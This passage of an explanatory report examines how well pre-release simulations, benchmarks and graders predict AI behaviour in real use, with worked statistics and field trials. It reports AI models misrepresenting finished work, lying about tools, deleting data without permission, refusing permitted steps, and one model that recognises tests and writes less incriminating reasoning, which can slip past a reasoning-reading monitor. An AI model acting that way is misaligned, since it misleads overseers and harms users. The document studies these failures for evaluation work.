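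The accuracy is still surprising, given that the conversations are old and many are very simple. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. An outside group could use such a forecast to tell a very rare problem from a common one, but not to check a company's claim that a problem had become 30% less frequent.

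Sheahan and Carroll report that WildChat's errors were about 37 times larger for six agent-related behaviours, such as lying about tools, than for the others. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times for dishonesty and similar behaviours, a group that includes all six. A few extreme values or a different way of averaging may explain the discrepancy, so the evidence that WildChat is worse for these behaviours is stronger than the evidence for how much worse.

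Outsiders also usually cannot read a model's full reasoning. In the main study, hiding it from the grader raised the average error for these misaligned behaviours from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. In Sheahan and Carroll's analysis, hiding it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty, where the grader has to know what the model believed.

Researchers can also use public conversations to compare companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 of them with 15 models from four developers, and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates conversations designed to expose serious misbehaviour, and the two rankings were almost identical (a correlation of 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both tests may mainly reflect ordinary faults, such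 as made-up facts, which would make the agreement weak evidence about serious misbehaviour. GPT-5.4 might also be biased towards other OpenAI models. A second judge, o3, gave nearly the same ranking, but it is also an OpenAI model and could share that bias.

### Rare events, new uses and graders

A random sample contains few examples of anything rare. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. The same failure would happen about 100 times in a billion real conversations.

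The researchers suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose one in 1,000 conversations is about a certain drug, and a failure occurs in one in 10,000 of those and in no others. Simulating 100,000 conversations about the drug would produce about ten failures, and dividing their failure rate by 1,000 would give the overall rate of one in ten million. But the tester has to know in advance which conversations are risky, so this would not help with unforeseen dangers.

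The search for new problems has had one success so far. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that an audit of simulated replies would have revealed it before release. However, they ran this audit afterwards, and the problem was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, they predicted that no new type of misaligned behaviour would appear in more than about 0.003% of replies, and their audit of 700,000 real conversations found none. This conclusion assumes the audit would detect any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times, a demanding assumption for subtle deception.

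Old conversations also cannot show how people will use an ability that no earlier model had. If a new model can make phone calls, for instance, replaying old requests will not reveal whom users will ask it to call. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show that the method works when a model gains such an ability. Targeted tests are still necessary for new abilities and for rare but severe harm.

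The same graders score the simulated and the real replies, so a forecast can match the rate measured after release even when both are wrong. Suppose a behaviour truly occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, and the grader also flags one harmless reply in 10,000. The measured rate will be about 20 per 100,000 both before and after release, and half of those cases will be false. People would have to read a sample of flagged and unflagged replies to detect this. OpenAI says its grader is less precise for fabricated facts, the behaviour with the most influence on the formal comparison.

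### Use in later releases

OpenAI has continued to use the method, but no other developer appears to have published a test of it on its own traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) included estimates from an early version and described them as experimental and sometimes significantly biased. By July, OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare those estimates with GPT-5.5's real rates. The procedure's last step, which is meant to hold the developer accountable for its forecasts, therefore failed at the first release after the study.

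In the July card, OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about 40% more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5 (0.07% of replies, up from 0.05%) and misrepresent finished work about 30% less often. It compared simulated rates for both models so that any fault in the environment that affected both equally would cancel out. It used a lenient threshold for significance (p < 0.1) and did not adjust for testing many behaviours. With 20 behaviours, about two would pass that threshold by chance even if nothing had changed.

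For coding agents, the simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take serious actions that a user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission. OpenAI saw a similar increase in size when it monitored its employees' real use of the model. This result from outside the original study is encouraging, but the card does not give enough detail to judge how close the match was.

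The simulation is not yet part of every release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update, does not list it among the tests. The card reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than the model it replaced in conversations about self-harm with simulated users designed to be difficult. OpenAI did not see this decline in trials with real users. A replay of ordinary conversations might have helped to explain why the two results differed.

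OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from employees. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of GPT-6 Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, but Astra may not be twice as safe. Its reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. That awareness probably does not explain the gap, since Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags on tasks where neither model showed it.

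A greater concern is that the monitor judges misbehaviour partly by reading the model's reasoning. The same card says that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating things in its reasoning, so some flags may be missing because the monitor did not recognise misbehaviour. Comparing the simulation with Astra's real coding traffic would not settle whether this happened if the same monitor scored both. People would need to inspect what each model did in a sample of runs, including runs the monitor had passed.

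## How can a proxy be checked against the real process?

Checking a proxy requires measuring the target too, at least on a small scale. The procedure has six steps, and one invented example illustrates most of them. A software company's coding agent has written 10,000 changes, and 60% of them pass the company's automated tests. The company wants to know what share of the 10,000 its own reviewers would accept, but they can't read every one.

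### 1. State the claim and what would refute it

Before anyone reviews a change, the company should write down a claim specific enough to be proved wrong, and how large an error it can tolerate. "Reviewers would accept at least half of the agent's changes" is specific enough, because it is clearly wrong if reviewers accept only 30% of a large random sample. "Our tests are a good guide to quality" is too vague for any result to refute. If the company waits until it has seen the results, it will be tempted to decide that 43% was close enough to half.

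The company can also work out in advance how many reviews the check would need. With 200 reviews, it could measure an acceptance rate near 30% to within about six percentage points, which is enough to test the claim about half. To reliably detect that a new version of the agent had raised acceptance from 30% to 35%, it would need about 1,400 reviews of each version.

The claim also determines which mistakes matter. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that might delete a database. A few confirmed cases are enough to show a problem, so the tester should search widely and accept false alarms, which a person can quickly rule out. If the claim is instead about how often something happens, false alarms and missed cases both distort the estimate.

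### 2. List the mechanisms and rank them

Nuclear engineers can't break a cooling pipe in a working reactor to see what happens, so they rely on computer simulations that simplify the physics. To decide what a simulation has to get right, they use a phenomena identification and ranking table. The process, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes in *Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table Process*, starts with a clearly defined technical issue and a review of what is already known. A panel of experts then lists the phenomena that might matter and ranks each one by its importance to safety and how much is known about it.

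In *Development of a PIRT (Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table)*, Hanson, Wilson and colleagues give a worked example in which a main coolant pipe breaks completely in a reactor at the Savannah River Site. They divided the accident into two phases, because what matters in the first two seconds may not matter once emergency cooling water arrives. Three panels independently scored each phenomenon from 1 to 9. In the first phase, for instance, the sudden boiling of coolant around the fuel scored 9 and dissolved gas scored 3.

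One of the panels then compared the three sets of scores and settled most differences by technical argument. Where disagreement remained, it kept the phenomenon and gave it the highest rank anyone had proposed. Only about 27% of the phenomena scored 5 or more, so later work could concentrate on those.

The software company's table might look like this:

| What affects acceptance | Importance | How well the company understands it |
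|---|---|---|
| Whether reviewers find the code readable | High | Poorly |
| Whether the code works in cases the tests miss | High | Fairly well |
| Whether the agent can revise its work after comments | Medium | Poorly |
| The mix of tasks | Medium | Well |
| The time of day of the review | Low | Poorly |

Readability should come first because it is important and poorly understood. The company can deal with the mix of tasks by reweighting results from its own records, and it can ignore the time of day despite knowing nothing about it.

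A full nuclear exercise can take months. One that the commission sponsored ran from September 2020 to April 2021, longer than many AI models stay current. A small company could make a rough table in an afternoon if a developer, a reviewer and someone who deals with customers each wrote their own list before comparing them. The table would still be useful after the model changed, because it depends on how the company reviews code rather than on which agent wrote it. Hanson and colleagues' ranking similarly applies whichever computer code the analysts later choose.

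Experts can rank things wrongly, as the team that ran the laboratory biology trial did when it expected novices to struggle with keeping cells alive. The table is therefore a list of things to test, and its rankings should change as results come in.

### 3. Restore one missing mechanism

The next step is to restore the most important missing mechanism and keep everything else the same. Zhou and colleagues did this with tau-bench by replacing the simulated customers with people while keeping the agent and the tasks. The software company can have its reviewers judge changes that the tests have already scored. It should not switch to a new model or let the agent revise its work at the same time, because it could not then tell what had caused the difference.

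A pilot by the US standards agency, NIST (2025), shows how hard it is to interpret a comparison in which several things change. It tested chat applications with scripted prompts, then with people who wrote their own messages, and scored them for risk (the maximum is 10, and higher is worse). These are its example results for three applications, plus a column that averages only the five questions that annotators answered in both tests:

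| Application | Scripted prompts | People, full score | People, same five questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.36 | 2.13 |
| TV guide that avoids spoilers | 2.29 | 4.29 | 2.88 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 2.80 | 2.84 |

On the five questions used in both tests, the TV guide's risk score was 0.6 points higher with real users than with the script. The full scores differ by 2.0 points, but half of the full score with real users comes from their own questionnaire answers, which the scripted test did not have, and annotators also answered two extra questions about the users' conversations.

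The meal planner's score fell by more than half, perhaps because its scripted prompts were unusually tricky. There were only eight, and one asked for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better". The script may still help find faults, but its score poorly predicts how often ordinary users will run into them.

Restoring mechanisms one at a time can also mislead if the mechanisms' effects overlap. Suppose clearer instructions alone raise the agent's acceptance rate from 30% to 38%, and a chance to revise alone raises it from 30% to 45%. Adding the two gains would predict 53%, but the company might get only 46% with both, because reviewers' comments contain much of the same information as the clearer instructions. The two most important mechanisms are worth testing in all four combinations.

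### 4. Measure both on the same items

The company now picks 200 of the 10,000 changes at random and has reviewers judge them without seeing the test results:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 60 | 60 |
| Failed the tests | 0 | 80 |

The sample has to include changes that failed the tests. A company that reviewed only the passing changes would save 80 reviews, but it couldn't find out whether its tests were rejecting good work. Here reviewers accepted none of the 80 failed changes, so the true share of acceptable changes among the failures is probably below about 4%.

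The tests and the reviewers agree on 140 of the 200 changes, or 70%. Whether that is poor depends on how often reviewers agree with one another, so two reviewers should independently judge some of the same changes. Suppose they agree on 80%. If both make mistakes at the same rate, e, and their mistakes are independent, then

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.80

and e is about 11%. A perfect grader would therefore agree with either reviewer only 89% of the time. The tests fall 19 points short of that limit, so they are missing something real, whereas a grader that reached 87% would have almost no room to improve. METR allowed for this kind of inconsistency when it had maintainers re-review human changes that their projects had already merged.

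Raw agreement can look high by chance. Two people who each accept 90% of changes at random will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If those two people agreed on 85% of changes, κ would be only 0.17. κ is 0.52 for the company's two reviewers, who agree on 80% of changes and accept about 30% each.

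Caban recommends kappa only when the same two people judge every item using simple categories such as accept or reject. Krippendorff's alpha can also handle more raters and missing ratings. Caban suggests a minimum alpha of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety and 0.80 for decisions about release. The last two thresholds are Caban's own proposals. The company's reviewers would probably fall short of all three, so they should agree on written standards before anyone tries to make the tests match their verdicts. Of the 55 papers on testing agents that Caban surveyed, 26 reported no measure of agreement that corrects for chance.

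High agreement between judges also does not, by itself, show that a proxy predicts real behaviour. Judges who read conversations with an unrealistically helpful simulated customer may agree perfectly on how well the agent did and still be wrong about how it would do with real customers.

### 5. Test whether changes in the proxy predict changes in the target

So far the company has compared tests and reviewers for one version of its agent. To release future updates on test results alone, it needs to know whether updates that raise the pass rate also raise acceptance. Medical statisticians ask the same question about surrogate endpoints. They collect many past trials, estimate each treatment's effect on the surrogate and on the true outcome, and see how well the first effect predicts the second.

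Suppose the company has measured both effects, in percentage points, for eight past updates:

| Update | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in pass rate | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 | +5 | +6 | +7 | +8 |
| Change in acceptance | −1 | +1 | 0 | +3 | +1 | +4 | +2 | +5 |

The best straight line through these points is

change in acceptance = −1.2 + 0.68 × change in pass rate

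The correlation is 0.82, but predictions for a single update are still uncertain. If a new update raises the pass rate by five points, the 95% prediction interval for the change in acceptance runs from −1.1 to +5.5, so acceptance could fall. The interval stays above zero only if the pass rate rises by about seven points or more. The company could release updates with gains that large on test results alone, provided they were similar to past updates, and should have reviewers check the rest.

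This step needs far more data than the others. To measure one change in the acceptance rate to within two percentage points either way, the company would need about 4,200 reviews of each version, or somewhat fewer if both versions attempted the same tasks. The step is therefore most practical when users already accept or reject the work and the company only has to record their decisions.

Measuring the two effects on separate samples of tasks is also safer, because a lucky draw in one small shared sample will raise both the pass rate and the acceptance rate and make the proxy look better than it is. Once the company has fitted a line, it can write down a forecast for the next update before measuring acceptance, as OpenAI did when it froze its forecasts for GPT-5.4.

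### 6. Read the transcripts

The first five steps can show that a proxy is wrong, but finding out why requires reading what the system did. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an agent attempted 40 cybersecurity challenges ten times each and did worse than expected. When the researchers read the logs of some failed attempts, they found that the agent had sometimes refused to carry out key steps, calling them "too dangerous", so its low score partly reflected unwillingness rather than inability.

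They knew from their reading what to look for, and then searched all the transcripts for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous". They concluded that they needed a more sophisticated method, because the search missed many refusals, which models word in varied ways.

Nobody can read thousands of long transcripts, so Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at a random sample along with cases that are likely to be informative:

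- successes that took suspiciously few steps, which may involve a shortcut
- runs that stopped at a limit on time or text
- failures on easy tasks by a model that solved harder ones
- tasks where the result varied widely between attempts

Kirgis and colleagues used similar clues to examine the airline half of tau-bench. They looked for tasks that almost no agent could do, and for tasks where more capable agents failed more often. Two language models, which were not shown the official result, then judged whether the agent's work should have counted as correct, and the researchers checked each task themselves. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had answer keys that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

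Removing the faulty tasks raised the average share of tasks that an agent completed in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. This implies an average of 1.6% on the faulty tasks. Some of this rise was inevitable, because the researchers looked for faults among the lowest-scoring tasks, and removing low scores raises any average. The researchers' own checks are better evidence that the tasks were faulty, and another team had independently found many of the same problems.

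The transcripts also showed a difference between Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, which had similar overall scores. On 13 sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's rules, and GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash. This difference would matter to an airline, since real customers will ask for refunds they are not entitled to.

Using language models to read transcripts could bring back the problem of unreliable graders. Kirgis and colleagues reply that finding a particular behaviour in a transcript is much easier than doing the task, and they recommend checking the labels against human judgements on transcripts that were not used to write the labelling instructions. That seems right for visible actions such as a wrong refund, but it is less convincing for motives, which a model's written reasoning may not reveal. If the transcripts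 suggest that a missing tool caused the failures, researchers can check by supplying the tool and running the test again.

### Combining many cheap scores with a few reviews

The company now has 200 reviews, which put acceptance at 30%, and test results for all 10,000 changes. Prediction-powered inference is a way to use both. For each change, let F be 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails, and let Y be 1 if a reviewer would accept it and 0 if not. It is always true that

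Y = F + (Y − F)

so the average of Y must equal the average of F plus the average of Y − F. The company can calculate the average of F from all 10,000 changes, and estimate the average of Y − F from the 200 that reviewers judged:

estimate = average proxy score on many items + average of (target − proxy) on a few

The first part is 60%. In the reviewed sample, Y − F is −1 for the 60 changes that passed but were unacceptable, and 0 for the other 140, so its average is −30%. The estimate is therefore 60% − 30% = 30%. The method corrects the tests' bias, however large, as long as the reviewed changes are a random sample of the whole set. If the company reviewed only changes that customers had complained about, the correction would be wrong.

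Here the estimate is no more precise than the reviews alone. The variance of an average is the variance of one item divided by the number of items, so the standard errors are

reviews alone: √(0.21/200) = 3.2 points

both combined: √(0.24/10,000 + 0.21/200) = 3.3 points

The tests disagree with the reviewers so often that subtracting the test results adds as much noise as it removes. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem with a weight, λ, that controls how much the proxy counts:

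estimate = average Y in the sample + λ × (average F overall − average F in the sample)

With λ = 0, the company ignores the tests, and with λ = 1 it gets the original method. The weight that gives the smallest standard error for an average is

λ = Cov(Y, F) / [Var(F) × (1 + n/N)]

where n is the number of reviews and N the number of other items with proxy scores. The covariance is 0.30 − 0.30 × 0.60, or 0.12, so λ is 0.12/(0.24 × 1.02), or about 0.49. The standard error falls to 2.7 points, as if people had reviewed about 280 changes instead of 200.

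The weight makes sense if we imagine an unlucky sample. Suppose 130 of the 200 reviewed changes had passed the tests, and reviewers had accepted 65. The reviews alone would give an estimate of 32.5%. But the sample's pass rate would be 65%, five points above the true 60%, so it would contain too many good changes. The tuned method subtracts 0.49 × 5 points, which brings the estimate down to about 30%.

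More test results would hardly help. With unlimited proxy scores, n reviews are worth n/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between proxy and target. In this case r is 0.53, so 200 reviews could never be worth more than 280. A better proxy would help much more:

| Correlation between proxy and target | What 200 reviews are worth, at most |
|---|---|
| 0.53 | 280 |
| 0.80 | 556 |
| 0.90 | 1,053 |

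Angelopoulos and colleagues report that the tuned version is essentially never worse than using the reviews alone, so a company that already has the test results might as well include them. But paying to generate new results can be a worse use of money than paying for more reviews. If each new change cost $1 and each review cost $50, then 10,000 changes would cost $10,000 and be worth about 80 extra reviews, while the same money would pay for 200.

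The same idea works for ranking models by people's preferences. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) reports more precise rankings when researchers combined human feedback with a language model's predictions of it. With perfect predictions, researchers could need almost no human feedback. The paper concludes that they still have to collect human feedback because people's preferences are noisy and no model reproduces them exactly.

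### Field trials have flaws too

These checks treat the more demanding measurement as the truth, but it can be wrong too. In early 2025, METR ran a careful trial of AI coding tools in which sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task, and compared how long the tasks took. The developers were slower with AI, but they overestimated how much it helped them by about 40 percentage points, so asking them would have been a very poor substitute for timing them.

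METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools. In February 2026, METR (2026) published the results along with a warning that they were unreliable:

| | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 of the original developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to risk having to do without AI. One developer did not finish any of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers choosier.

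Suppose, for example, that AI cuts the time a developer needs by 10% on half of their tasks and by 50% on the other half, an average saving of 30%. If the developer keeps half of the tasks with the 50% saving out of the trial, the average saving in the trial falls to 23%. METR therefore thinks the second trial probably understates the benefit. It believes that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

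Time was also hard to measure, because developers who used AI agents often worked on something else while they waited. Some said they did different kinds of tasks with AI, or did them to a different standard, so the time saved might not match the value gained. Speed is itself a proxy for the value of work. In a later survey of 349 technical workers, METR found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated the gain in value at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question.

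METR is considering several new trial designs, each with a weakness. Giving all developers the same tasks would stop them from choosing which ones to submit, but would make the work less realistic. Assigning each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it would also stop them from holding back tasks, but more developers might refuse to join, and the trial would be less able to detect a real effect. Higher pay and shorter trials might persuade more developers to give up AI for a while. METR expects trials to become more expensive as working without AI becomes a bigger sacrifice.

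### Checks that outlast a model

METR's second trial took six months from its start to the published warning, and the laboratory biology trial took about eight months from start to publication. New models appear every few months, so by the time a trial is finished, its results may describe a model that few people still use. Developers still have reason to run trials alongside cheap tests, because some findings last much longer than others.

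The list of mechanisms and a measure of how often reviewers agree may hold for years. A trial that compares two designs, such as a medical chatbot that asks follow-up questions and one that does not, may also remain useful after the underlying model changes. The size of the proxy's error goes out of date fastest, because a new model can write longer code or learn to exploit the tests.

The company should therefore measure that error again for each new model, but the repeat check can be small. Suppose earlier reviews firmly established that reviewers accept 50% of the changes that pass the tests. About 85 new reviews of passing changes would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 35%. At half an hour each, they would take one person roughly a week. If the rate has fallen, the company can run a fuller study, and if not, it can keep using the tests.

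How much more checking to do depends on how serious a mistake would be. A company that can release an update to 1% of its users and withdraw it the next day may learn more from doing that than from a long trial. This does not work for harms that nobody can undo or that users would not notice. For those, it may be worth delaying a release until a slower check is finished.

### Panels of real users and official guidance

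Much of the delay in a trial comes from recruiting people and setting up the study. A standing panel would avoid repeating that work for every model. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, propose one as part of FRAME, a forum based at Virginia State University. Large groups of people would do set tasks remotely with commercial AI systems and describe how they used the systems, worked around them or gave up on them. FRAME would turn the results into regular indicators of how useful and frustrating each system is. Sponsors would share the cost, so organisations would not each have to build a testing programme.

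Schwartz and Waters call the variety in how people phrase requests and act on the answers "user entropy". Most tests try to remove this variety, but FRAME would measure it. Measuring it would address the part of the process that went wrong in the UK medical trial.

The proposal shares some weaknesses with other tests. Panel members would do substitutes for dangerous tasks, and people who test AI systems regularly may become better at using them than the public is. Their descriptions may also be inaccurate, as the developers' estimates of their own speed were. A panel would be more convincing if it recorded what people achieved, included a group without AI, and brought in some new members each time.

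Official guidance so far covers running benchmarks more fully than checking them against real use. In January 2026 NIST released a draft, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST says in the announcement that such tests "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives". In February it added statistical methods for estimating the uncertainty in benchmark scores and demonstrated them on 22 models.

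NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, completed its first guidance in July, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance (NAAIMES, 2026) also covers automated tests, but it leaves out how to interpret the results, the step where most mistakes in this field occur.

Two later NIST drafts address the problem more directly. In August, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduced a four-stage method for organisations to design their own assessments of a system's real-world impact. In November, NIST asked for comments on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft about measuring uplift, the extra ability that people gain from AI. ("SI", for "Super Intelligence", is the US government's current term for AI.) Uplift is the hardest of these things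 to measure, as METR found, because it requires people who are willing to work without AI.
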